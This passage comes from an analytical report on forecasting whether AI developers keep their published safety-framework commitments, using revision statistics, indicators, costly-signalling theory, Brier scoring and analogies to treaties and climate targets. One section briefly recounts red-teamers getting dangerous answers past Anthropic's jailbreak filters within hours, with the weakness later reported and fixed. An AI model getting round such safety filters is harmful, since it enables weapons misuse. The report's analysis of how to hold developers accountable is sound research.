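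The Seoul promise is easier to check. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), 16 companies agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, reported that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six companies an F and none a grade above B-. So at least six published on time, and more did if incomplete efforts such as xAI's draft count.

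By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish safety frameworks and 12 had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). This is a poor result, because the promise only required them to write and publish a document. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. The leading American developers all had, though Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before making the promise.

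### How many commitments survive a revision

To grade a framework, outsiders also need to know how often developers relax their commitments. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time. Across 12 revisions, the developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 536 commitments in the earlier texts, or 43%, though the rate varied widely.

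| Revision | Commitments in the earlier version | Weakened, removed or relocated |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 47 (64%) |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 56 (81%) |
| OpenAI, trial version to version 2 | 41 | 30 (73%) |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 17 (52%) |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 6 (15%) |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 40 | 9 (23%) |
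| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 48 | 24 (50%) |

If every revision were average, a commitment would have a 57% chance of surviving one revision intact and about a one in three chance of surviving two. These figures are rough because Zhu counted a change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as a weakening, left out most of Anthropic's smaller revisions, and relied on AI models to check the coding. Many of the commitments were also minor.

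The record is worse for pause commitments. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the 12 frameworks. Four of those eight companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, according to a panel of reviewers cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, chose the panel, and reviewers more sympathetic to the companies might have judged them less harshly. Still, a grader who knows only that a leading developer has made a demanding pause commitment should probably start by putting the chance that it will be kept well below 50%.

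### How far to move from the base rate

Suppose a grader starts with a 40% chance that Alder will keep its promise to protect its model weights from theft by states. Alder then hires an outside firm to try to steal the weights every three months. How much this should change the estimate depends on how many developers would do the same and still not keep the promise.

Suppose a developer has a 40% chance of keeping such a promise, and that 60% of developers that keep it would hire the firm, compared with 20% of those that don't. A developer that will keep the promise is then three times as likely to hire the firm, so hiring it raises the odds that the promise will be kept from 40:60 to 120:60, or 67%. But if 50% of the developers that break the promise would also hire the firm, because it impresses customers, the odds rise only to 48:60, or 44%.

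An indicator that is easy to fake is weak evidence that a developer will keep its commitments, because developers that will break theirs can display it too. Nobody has measured how common any indicator is among developers that keep to their safety frameworks and among those that don't, so graders have to guess. They should also avoid counting related evidence twice, since a company with a large security budget will usually have a large security team.

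### Whether the developer can do it

A commitment is harder to keep if it depends on a safeguard that nobody has invented yet. Alaga and colleagues suggest asking whether the necessary science and technology exist, whether they will exist by the deadline, and whether anyone else has done the same thing. Independent experts can answer these questions without much help from the company, so difficulty is one of the more dependable indicators of whether a commitment will be kept. However, a company can make a task look easier by presenting a prototype as a finished system, or make it look harder if it wants an excuse. Companies also may not keep easy commitments, as when Anthropic abandoned its promise to define ASL-4.

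Money, staff and time already committed to a promise are evidence that a company is serious, and they reduce what it still has to commit. Outsiders can look for job advertisements, new facilities, and interim deadlines that the company has met. Alaga and colleagues also count political and social capital, which matters if a promise depends on other companies or on favourable treatment by regulators. The easiest way to fake this indicator is to relabel ordinary spending. Every AI company protects its trade secrets anyway, for example, so a grader should ask what the company bought because of the promise.

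### What the text and the organisation reveal

Two people reading a precise promise will agree on what would break it. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement between their scorers to vaguely worded commitments, such as the one to protect children. A grader can test whether a promise is precise by asking two colleagues separately what evidence would prove a breach.

A commitment's precision is better evidence that outsiders will notice a breach than that the company will avoid one. Precision makes a breach more embarrassing, but it also gives the company a reason to remove the precise part beforehand. Google DeepMind once illustrated its threshold for AI research with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. Zhu found that it later deleted the figure, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A company can also be precise about things that hardly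 matter. According to METR, xAI relies more heavily than most on numerical benchmarks, yet it weakened half of its commitments in June 2026 and published no account of the changes.

A company also needs somebody whose job is to keep its promise. Alaga and colleagues want one group of people to carry out a framework and another to oversee it, with the first group protected from interference, for instance by the product team. Outsiders can see whether a company names a responsible officer, has a channel for complaints and publishes its own lapses, but rarely whether safety staff get their way. Wang and colleagues credited only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, with empowering their trust and safety teams. Job titles are weak evidence of influence because they are easy to create, and the leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team had impressive ones. A documented case of safety staff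 stopping a launch is better evidence because it is much harder to fake.

Outsiders can easily check the rules for amending a commitment, because they are usually in the document. A commitment is easier to relax when fewer people must agree and less notice is required. An escape clause is another warning sign, because the company is saying when it might lower its safeguards. A company can make its rules look stricter than they are by giving a veto to people it can replace. A notice period gives no protection if the company can delete it without notice.

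Past relaxations show what a company does when a promise becomes inconvenient. A rival's relaxations also matter, because *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one developer lowers its standards, others come under market pressure to follow. To find relaxations, a grader has to compare versions of the text. Zhu estimates that someone who read only the developers' own accounts of their revisions would have been unable to identify 64% of the important changes, and would have had no hint of 30%. Readers would have missed weakenings more often than improvements. Developers also replaced nine files without changing the web address or version label, and two of those replacements substantively changed a commitment.

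Counting the promises a developer has relaxed can mislead, because a company can keep a clean record by never promising anything definite, while one that logs its changes as openly as Anthropic gives critics more to find. A grader should instead consider what share of its promises a developer has relaxed and how demanding those promises were.

### What it costs to keep or break the promise

A safeguard with a fixed price gets easier to afford as a company grows. If security against attacks by states costs Alder $2 billion, that is 40% of its annual revenue when it takes in $5 billion and 4% when it takes in $50 billion. A pause gets more expensive, because the sales it puts at risk grow with the company. A rapidly growing developer may therefore become more likely to build expensive security but less likely to pause while building it.

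Outsiders can find a company's revenue in its published accounts, but companies seldom say what a safeguard costs, and they have reasons to exaggerate. A company that claims a high cost looks generous if it keeps its promise and has an excuse if it doesn't.

A grader can judge a company's legal exposure by checking whether a promise appears in the document the company has designated under a law such as California's. A company can mislead the grader by using the same headings in that document and its voluntary policy but putting the firm wording only in the voluntary policy. Occasionally a promise that seems to have been dropped has become easier to enforce. In version 3 of its voluntary policy, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to its compliance framework. Zhu counts such moves as weakenings, but an attorney general might not. Outsiders can't check how those commitments have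 changed since, because Anthropic has withdrawn the three earlier versions of the compliance framework.

### Costly signals

People who study international relations face a similar problem. A government that says it wants peace may be sincere, or may want its rivals to relax. The political science paper *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that people can't credibly reveal private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it. One remedy is a costly signal, a statement or action that will hurt the sender if it doesn't follow through. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea to AI in a study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and distinguished four types of costly signal.

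| Type | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | How Alder might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | If it backs down | A public commitment to test models | Promise customers and staff that it will pause |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Build a secure data centre before it needs one |
| Instalment costs | In the future, as it carries on | Sustained verification of AI systems | Pay outside inspectors every quarter |
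| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to recover the money depending on what it does | More interpretable AI models | Redesign its models so that later safety checks are cheaper |

Safety frameworks mostly rely on tied hands, meaning that backing down would hurt the developer. How much it hurts depends on how many people notice and how much they mind, and a company that relaxes a promise early, with a good explanation, may suffer very little. A sunk cost, such as Alder's secure data centre, is harder to fake because the company has already spent the money. But the spending only shows that Alder was serious at the time, and new leaders could use the data centre for something else.

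Instalment costs are probably the most useful to a grader, because they provide fresh evidence until the promise falls due. If Alder stops paying its inspectors, outsiders get a warning while they can still object. OpenAI's expensive monitoring of Astra provides the same kind of evidence, if someone outside the company can confirm that the monitoring continues. CSET cautions that companies may think about these costs differently from governments, so an expense that an official sees as a sacrifice may be ordinary marketing to a developer.

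### Three known outcomes

The indicators should correctly predict cases whose outcomes are already known. The table shows what a grader could have learned before Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, before it dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, and before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The forecasts in the last row are rough judgements.

| Indicator | Security against insiders | Pause commitment | Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
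|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | High for staff who need access to the weights | Low for a pause, but very high for the security that would end it | Low |
| Resources | Some work under way | Anthropic had removed its promise to save money for a pause | Heavy spending on monitoring since August |
| Precision | Moderate, with unclear terms | Clear duty, undefined higher levels | No published standard to meet |
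| Staff and oversight | Named officer | Named officer | Leaders could overrule safety advisers |
| Amendment | By Anthropic, without notice | By Anthropic, without notice | Not needed |
| Past relaxations | Several small ones, then the ASL-4 definition | The insider rule as well | Many in April 2025 |
| Cost | Moderate | Possibly years of delay | Sales of one model for a while |
| Legal exposure | None | Slight | Slight |
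| Forecast | 45% that Anthropic meets the standard as written | 10% that Anthropic keeps the commitment | 30% that OpenAI withholds a model that does worse on alignment |

In the spring of 2025, a grader would have had reasons for both hope and doubt about whether Anthropic would meet its security standard. Wang and colleagues, using documents from before 2025, gave Anthropic credit for detecting insider threats but not for restricting access to the weights to staff who needed it. Greenblatt later complained about employees with that kind of access, so a grader could have spotted the weakness in advance. But a grader couldn't have known that Anthropic's staff disagreed about what the standard required, because Karnofsky revealed this only in 2026.

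Most of the evidence suggested that the company would not keep its pause commitment. The cost of pausing could be enormous, the company could amend the text, and it had already relaxed two other commitments in the previous year. A grader using these indicators would have predicted the outcome correctly, but one using only the base rate would have done nearly as well.

A grader who relied on the framework's text would have wrongly expected OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because nothing in the text clearly required OpenAI to withhold it. OpenAI's conduct in August was a better guide, because the company had just accepted costly delays for security. It also had little to lose by skipping one model, which should have raised the estimated chance that it would withhold Astra. This case tests whether OpenAI would give something up for safety, which is related to keeping a promise but doesn't require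 one.

All of this is easier to see in hindsight. The indicators come partly from studying these companies, so it is unsurprising that they fit two of the three cases. After Anthropic's February revision, someone claimed to have predicted it. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* looked for a dated source, initially found none, and suspected "a retrodiction masquerading as a prediction". Others did leave a record of their predictions, including the participant in the 2025 discussion who described the later change quite accurately. But people tend to remember warnings that came true better than those that didn't.

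### Existing forecasts

A few people have made public forecasts about these policies. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, the question *Will Anthropic's RSP security commitments* asks whether the security commitments Anthropic had made by October 2023 would cause it to pause scaling for at least a month. Traders put the chance at 21% in February 2025 and 11% that October.

Someone asked in the market's comments what would happen if Anthropic dropped the commitments. The market's creator answered that it would resolve as No unless Anthropic replaced them with commitments that were roughly as strong or stronger in every respect. So at least one person had considered that Anthropic might weaken its commitments before this happened. However, the market was about whether Anthropic would pause, not whether it would keep its commitments. If Anthropic had finished its security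 work in time, it would have kept its commitments without pausing, and the market would still have resolved as No.

Other forecasts concern when a promise will fall due. Traders in Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* gave a 6% chance that Anthropic would do so before the end of 2025. Traders in Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* gave a 63% chance that it would do so before July 2030. Anthropic has since stopped defining future levels, so it may never make the announcement these traders were betting on.

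FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had a similar difficulty with a question about whether Anthropic will make an ASL-4 determination by May 2027. Anthropic declared in November that it had met its research threshold, but it didn't name a model, so the declaration didn't directly settle the question. When a developer rewrites its commitments, it can unintentionally make forecasts about them impossible to score.

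### Asking better questions

Forecasters can avoid most of these problems by saving a copy of the commitment and agreeing in advance how to treat any weakening of it. A question about Alder might read: "If Alder announces before 2029 that a model can help make biological weapons, will an outside auditor confirm within 30 days that Alder meets the security standard in its framework of 1 December 2026?" Any weakening of the standard counts as a No. If Alder makes no such announcement before 2029, nobody gets a score.

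It helps to estimate separately whether a developer will leave a promise intact until it falls due and whether it will then do what the promise requires. If a forecaster gives Alder a 50% chance of the first and, given that, an 80% chance of the second, the likelihood of fulfilment is 40%. The amendment rules and past relaxations matter mostly for the first estimate, and technical difficulty and staffing for the second. A forecaster who considers only compliance would overestimate the likelihood of fulfilment at 80%.

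Alaga and colleagues suggest using surveys, group discussions and audits to grade frameworks, and the same methods would work for forecasts. They would prefer a survey to include more than 20 experts, and warn that people in a discussion may move towards the best-known expert's view instead of the best-argued one. An auditor could be more accurate than any group of outsiders, because an auditor could see budgets and internal deadlines, which are some of the best evidence.

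### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the usual way to score such forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome across all the questions, where the outcome is 1 if the company kept the promise and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

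Under this score, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a promise has a 70% chance of being kept, a forecaster who answers 70% can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, while one who answers 100% can expect a penalty of 0.30.

| Question | Forecast | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Anthropic meet the insider standard as written? | 0.45 | 0 | 0.2025 |
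| Does Anthropic keep the pause commitment? | 0.10 | 0 | 0.0100 |
| Does OpenAI hold back the model? | 0.30 | 1 | 0.4900 |
| **Average** | | | **0.234** |

The average score is barely better than answering 50% every time would give, and it depends almost entirely on one case. A forecast of 0.60 on the OpenAI question would have made the average 0.124. Three results are too few to show whether the indicators work.

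Ten promises would also be too few to test a forecaster. If a forecaster gives each promise a 70% chance and is right, companies will keep between five and nine of the ten about 92% of the time. If the true chance is only 50%, they will still do so about 62% of the time. These calculations also assume that the promises are independent, which they aren't. When Anthropic wrote version 3, it weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments at once, so a forecaster who foresaw that one decision would have appeared to be right dozens of times.

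Forecasters could begin with promises that fall due soon, such as Anthropic's two Roadmap goals for 1 January 2027 and OpenAI's computing pledge, which ends in July. They will wait longer for results on the most demanding commitments, because most fall due only when a model reaches a threshold, and developers have often rewritten such commitments before then.

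## Whether an ambitious commitment later broken does more good than a modest one kept

A promise can do some good before a developer breaks it. One developer, Alder, might promise to protect its model weights from theft by states, while another, Birch, promises only to protect its weights from criminal groups. If Alder works on this for two years and then gives up, its weights may still be safer than Birch's, even though Birch kept its promise. But people may have relied on Alder's promise, and other companies will have seen Alder break it. A fair comparison has to count the work each promise led to, the harm done by breaking one, and the effect on other developers.

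### The effort behind ASL-3

The best evidence on effort is Karnofsky's inside account, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, of how Anthropic prepared for its third safety level. He believes the policy led the company to make its models harder to jailbreak than it otherwise would have. Researchers gave priority to inventing filters largely because the policy put pressure on them to. Engineers then had to fit the filters into the products and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that resell Claude to run the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own ideas about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without a public goal, only some of them would have made the work a priority, and the protection would have been weak.

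The promise also had an effect after Anthropic met it. The company wrote a report explaining why it believed it satisfied the ASL-3 standard. When someone later proposed loosening a filter, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky is less sure about security. He thinks it was good that the policy led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, but he has mixed feelings about how much of the work went into protecting model weights and a few special controls.

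This is one insider's testimony, and he gave it while defending a revision he had led. He can't know what Anthropic would have done without the policy, and it might have built filters anyway to avoid a scandal over biological weapons. He does acknowledge that he is "pretty uncertain" whether the work on jailbreaks deserved all the energy it got.

Habryka doubts that it achieved much. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, he estimated that a person could get a dangerous answer out of any model with roughly ten hours' work, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a weapon. Another commenter pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which the filters didn't yet cover. One of the people behind that example confirmed the mistake, but said they had later got past the biological filters too, in about 40 hours, and that the weakness had been fixed after they reported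 it. A single trick that works on every question is much harder to find. The British government's AI Security Institute took many months to find one. So the filters probably slow attackers down and expose some of them to monitoring, without stopping a skilled and patient one.

Anthropic kept its promise to build the filters, so the episode is good evidence that a demanding target can produce work when people can reach it. It shows less about ambitious promises that are later broken. The fourth level is a better case for that, and Karnofsky saw less urgency there than he had at the third. Anthropic logged the launch of its experimental projects on extreme security on 2 April 2026, about five weeks after it dropped the promise that had seemed to require such security. The old promise may have helped draw attention to the subject, but the projects started because of the small, dated goal.

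### Experiments with hard goals

Psychologists have studied this question in other settings for decades. *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), by Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, reviews 35 years of experiments involving more than 40,000 people and over 100 kinds of task. Typically, the experimenters gave some people a specific, difficult goal and told others to do their best. People with the difficult goal did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations on average, depending on the meta-analysis. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to between the 66th and 79th percentiles.

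Logging truck drivers in one field study had been loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit when Latham and a colleague asked them to aim for 94%. They got no bonus for succeeding, but within months they were loading above 90%.

A goal can raise performance even if most people miss it. Experimenters have often set the hard goal at a level only about one participant in ten could reach, and the group as a whole still did better than people given an easy goal. This is the strongest support in the research for ambitious promises, since it means a developer could miss its target and still end up safer than one that met an easier target.

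However, Locke and Latham found that the benefit stops growing when people reach the limit of their ability, and that performance can drop if they stop feeling committed to the goal. The staff Karnofsky describes, who choose between long shots and gradual improvement, seem to have stopped believing in a target. On complicated tasks, people can even do worse with a distant goal than with no goal. In a 1999 experiment by Latham and Gerard Seijts, students earned money by making toys while prices kept changing. Those with only a final target earned less than those told to do their best, but those with both final and intermediate targets earned the most.

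Goals that seem almost impossible have a poorer record. *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (Gary, Yang and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments in which participants managed a simulated business with either a moderate goal or a very demanding one. The demanding goal didn't improve average performance, but it made the results more spread out, because a few participants did much better with it while many gave it up for a lower goal of their own or just tried to avoid bankruptcy. A wider spread may be acceptable for a company's profits, but it is bad when the risk is catastrophic, because one developer's excellent security doesn't make up for the theft of another's model.

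Hard goals can also distort what people report. In *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (2004), Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma had people make words from sets of letters and score themselves. Those with a specific goal were more likely to overstate their scores, especially if they had narrowly missed it. Karnofsky denies that Anthropic made unreasonable calls about its thresholds, but he describes this kind of pressure, and Anthropic, like the participants, assesses its own work.

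Most of these experiments lasted hours or days and tested individuals, who couldn't rewrite their goals in public or spend years inventing the methods they needed. The results make it plausible that ambitious commitments produce more safety work up to a point, but they don't show where that point is for a developer.

### Who relied on the promises

A developer's broken promise can harm people who made decisions because of it, whereas a student who misses a target in an experiment harms nobody. Critics of version 3 say many people had made such decisions.

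In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, who thought that Anthropic and its staff had used the company's commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider tougher rules. He suspected, but couldn't confirm, that they had also used the commitments to attract investors.

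Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded part of this. He agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but thought the impression that Anthropic wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities had mattered much more. He rejected the claim about regulation, saying the early commitments were meant to show governments that such rules could work. But he said that many employees, including himself, had shown poor judgement in making the promises sound more "ironclad" than they were.

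Ruben Bloom, who works on LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 not to worry so much because the company wouldn't push the frontier. When that stopped being true, he said, they pointed to the safety framework instead. If his account is right, people relied on the second promise partly because it seemed firmer than the first.

The commenter aysja also wrote that people had made career decisions because of the pause commitment. Karnofsky replied that such claims were probably partly true, but that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what, and who had made important plans as a result. He had mostly seen one quotation, from Evan Hubinger, who disputes how critics read it. Karnofsky's request for evidence is reasonable, but people rarely record why they took a job, and someone who now regrets joining Anthropic has little reason to announce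 it.

Habryka thinks the greatest harm was to the wider field of AI safety. In his view, people hoped that companies and governments would adopt if-then commitments, so they worked on testing models for dangerous abilities, which would supply the "if", instead of arguing for an immediate slowdown. He guessed that about 60% of the field's talent and money had gone into plans of this kind. He now considers if-then commitments dead and wants people to turn to policies that would slow AI directly.

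Several people disputed Habryka's account of the history. Karnofsky said that interest in testing models came before the commitments, that testing had other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither testing nor the commitments. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, said that few of her staff had left full-time technical safety jobs to join, though another commenter listed 14 who had already been involved in AI safety in some way. Habryka withdrew his claim that Anthropic's policy had directed most of the company's safety work, and put the share at 15% to 20%.

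His 60% is a guess, and the people he has in mind can still use their skills, since governments and companies need to know what models can do even if no pause depends on it. Karnofsky also sees less political support for an immediate slowdown than for rules based on testing, so the alternative might have achieved nothing. Still, the more impressive a promise is, the more likely people are to stop working on something else because of it, and a promise as modest as Birch's to keep out criminals would not have led anyone to abandon a campaign for regulation.

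### Breaking a promise early or late

Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for its early announcement but insisted that it should still face consequences. He argued that a company can be right to break a promise and still deserve blame for making one it was bound to break. Habryka defended this on practical grounds, saying that if companies suffer nothing when they drop their promises, they will make the next ones just as carelessly.

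Karnofsky, by contrast, worries that if people treat every loosening of a commitment as dishonourable, companies will become afraid to admit mistakes and will keep policies that don't work. He accepts, though, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

Both worries depend on whether a developer loses more goodwill by revising a commitment openly or quietly. Suppose, as an invented example, that an early, open revision loses Alder 10 units of goodwill, and a late, quiet one loses it 20 if people notice and nothing if they don't. Alder then does better to revise quietly unless it expects people to notice more than half the time. Zhu's comparison of frameworks found that someone relying on developers' own accounts couldn't have identified 64% of the important changes. If critics noticed only the other 36%, Alder would lose about 7 units on average by revising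 quietly, compared with 10 by revising openly. Critics can change this by comparing the texts themselves and by being gentler with companies that disclose changes early.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's announcement counts as early. The company announced the change before it had to pause, but Thomas said staff had been able to read early discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025, and drafts had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. Someone who took a job there in the summer of 2025 because of the pause commitment relied on a text that some insiders already expected to change. Anthropic could have reduced that harm by publishing its doubts while it was still drafting the new policy.

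One reader of Mowshowitz's post had lost all faith in Anthropic's statements, but was also distressed that people were criticising Anthropic more than OpenAI, which in the reader's view had never taken safety seriously. A developer that promised nothing has no promise to break, so if people react only to broken promises, they give every developer a reason to promise less.

Williams and Freund wrote in their GovAI analysis that Anthropic might regain trust by following through on its new policy. Anthropic's fairly good record on the first Roadmap goals should help, but those goals were less demanding, and people who felt misled about a pause may not be very reassured by an internal report delivered on time.

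### What other developers did next

Mowshowitz predicted the revision would make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and Williams and Freund feared those companies would use it as an excuse. The record since February 2026 doesn't show a general retreat from safety commitments.

Google DeepMind was the first test, because it revised its framework less than eight weeks after Anthropic's change. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis from a GovAI team, the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, and began to track some dangers earlier. The new standard is still only a strengthened version of RAND's second level. But by Zhu's count, this revision weakened, removed or relocated 15% of the commitments in the earlier text, compared with 52%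 in the company's previous revision, which came five months before Anthropic's change.

Google DeepMind's reasoning resembles Anthropic's. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that some safeguards would protect society only if all the relevant organisations adopted them. It also allows the company to treat the risk from releasing a model as low if equally capable models are already available with few protections. But OpenAI had already used this argument in the escape clause it added in April 2025, so a company can reach it without Anthropic's example.

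OpenAI left its Preparedness Framework unchanged and adopted stricter rules for training after the Hugging Face breach. It also accepted expensive delays in August and shelved a finished model in September. Mowshowitz had predicted the opposite, but the breach itself had given OpenAI strong reasons to act this way.

xAI fits the prediction better. It weakened half of its commitments in June 2026, four months after Anthropic's revision, but it gave no public account of the changes, so nothing except the timing connects them. In their latest revisions, Meta and Microsoft each weakened, removed or relocated less than a quarter of their commitments.

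None of this rules out an effect. A company that lowered its standards because Anthropic had done so would be unlikely to admit it, and another might never make a promise it otherwise would have made. But developers were already relaxing their frameworks at a high rate before February 2026, so anyone who blames Anthropic for a later relaxation has to explain why it wouldn't have happened anyway.

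Karnofsky hoped that other companies would copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but by early December no other leading developer appeared to have adopted regular public reports of this kind. The GovAI team notes that Google DeepMind's April framework doesn't include them and suggests that the company do something similar. OpenAI now requires a written safety argument before major training runs, but it is written for the company's own senior leaders. Legislation may spread the practice faster than imitation, because California and the European Union already expect developers to give regulators broadly similar information, as Williams and Freund point out.

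Anthropic's original promise had a clearer influence. By GovAI's count, 11 other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic published the first one, and many of them used it as a model. Fewer of them would probably have included conditions for halting development if Anthropic had promised only what it knew it could deliver. Several have since weakened or dropped their pause commitments.

### Treaties that ask for little

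Scholars of international law have debated a similar problem. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, in *On Compliance* (1993), observed that states generally keep their treaties, and that violations usually result from unclear wording, limited capacity and the time that change takes. They concluded that helping states to comply works better than threatening them.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states may keep their treaties mainly because the treaties require little of them. They measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deep agreement brings larger gains, but it also gives each state more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. A state that signs only shallow agreements can comply with all of them without changing its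 behavior.

The same measure can be applied to Alder and Birch, using invented figures for the yearly risk that each removes.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Risk it would have removed without a promise (in 10,000) | 2 | 2 |
| Risk it promised to remove | 6 | 2 |
| Risk it actually removed | 3 | 2 |
| Kept its promise? | No | Yes |
| Risk removed because of the promise | 1 | 0 |

Birch has the better record of keeping its word, but its promise made no difference to what it did. This comparison is hard to make for real developers because nobody can observe what they would have done without a promise. Outsiders can see that Anthropic began its security projects on time, but they can only guess whether it would have begun them without a published goal.

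The argument also supports ambitious promises less than it first seems to. Downs and his colleagues thought that deep agreements needed strong enforcement, which safety frameworks mostly lack, so their theory predicts that ambitious voluntary promises will fail. Safety frameworks also differ from treaties, which are exchanges. A state that breaks a trade agreement deprives the other parties of something they bargained for, and they can raise their own tariffs in return. When a developer relaxes its framework, no other party has a right to compensation, and a rival that retaliates by lowering its own safeguards makes everyone less safe.

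### Climate targets that disappeared

Companies' climate targets are a closer match, because companies set them voluntarily and can usually drop them without legal consequences. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in the Nature Climate Change study *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 companies with targets to reduce their emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61%) met their targets, 88 (8%) missed them, and 320 (31%) stopped reporting on them.

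Among the companies that reported a result, 88% had succeeded. That figure makes the record look far better than it was because it leaves out commitments that quietly disappeared. Similarly, the latest version of a framework doesn't show the promises its developer has removed.

The researchers also found that companies received more favourable media coverage and better environmental ratings when they announced their targets. When companies missed those targets, the researchers found no significant change in share prices, media coverage, ratings or shareholder proposals on the environment. The press reported only three of the 88 failures. A company could therefore gain by announcing a target and lose almost nothing by missing it, which gives it a reason to promise more than it intends to do.

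This is a warning about ambitious promises in general, but AI developers face different conditions. There are only a few leading developers, and many people read their frameworks line by line. Newspapers widely reported Anthropic's February revision as a retreat from its central promise. Its smaller changes in 2025 got much less attention, and in that respect look more like the climate targets.

The climate targets were also easier to judge. Each had a date and a number, whereas many safety commitments fall due only when a developer decides that its model has crossed a threshold. The pandemic reduced emissions in 2020, so some companies may have met their targets by luck. Partial success can also be worth more with emissions than with safeguards. A company that promises to cut its emissions by 30% and manages 20% has delivered two thirds of the benefit, but a developer that blocks two thirds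 of the routes to its model weights may still lose them through one of the others.

### When each kind of promise does better

An ambitious promise is most likely to be worth making when the work towards it is useful even if the developer never finishes. Many measures against state-backed thieves also hinder criminals, so Alder would gain some protection even if it abandoned the attempt. It would gain much less if it had spent the money on a facility that provides no protection until it is complete.

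Both the goal-setting experiments and Karnofsky's account suggest that staff also have to believe they can make progress, and that a distant promise therefore needs nearer ones alongside it. Alder could promise security against criminal groups by next year and against states two years later, with a published test at each stage. If Alder then dropped the last stage, it would already have done at least as much as Birch.

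Alder can limit the harm from failure by saying how likely it thinks failure is. If it published a 30% chance of being ready in time, people deciding where to work or which laws to support could plan for it to miss the deadline. It would also need to update that figure as soon as its own staff began to doubt it. A developer that lets recruits and legislators treat an unlikely promise as a guarantee may do more harm than one that never made the promise.

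A modest promise does more good when other people have to rely on it. A legislator who wants to require filters across the industry needs a company that has run them reliably, and a rival deciding whether to delay needs to know what Alder will certainly do. A modest promise is also safer when a developer tests its own models and would have to stop its business if it missed the target, because that threat may affect the test results more than the safeguards.

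But Birch's promise deserves credit only if it made Birch do something it wouldn't have done otherwise. Outsiders could check whether Birch increased its security spending after making the promise, or did more than similar companies that had promised nothing. If the promise changed nothing, even a small improvement from Alder's broken promise would have done more good, provided nobody had relied on Alder to keep it.

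## How a rubric can weigh stringency against the likelihood of fulfilment

If a broken promise can still do some good, a grader needs a way to compare it with a modest promise that the developer keeps. The scorecards published so far don't offer one. They mostly grade what frameworks contain rather than how much of it developers will carry out.

### What existing scorecards measure

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed scorecard, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They marked 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. Within each group, criteria the researchers thought more important carry greater weight. A framework gets one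 of seven marks between 0% and 100% on each criterion.

Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that combined the best passage on each criterion from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%.

The researchers took every promise at face value. They note that their scores can't show failures such as xAI's release of its model Grok 4 without a report on its test results, which the company had promised in its framework to share. They did give firm wording more credit than phrases like "we may consider", and xAI's marks fell when it replaced a promise of outside testing with a statement that it might show testers some documents. The lower marks reflect only the new wording, so a company that had written the weaker version from the start would have got the same marks.

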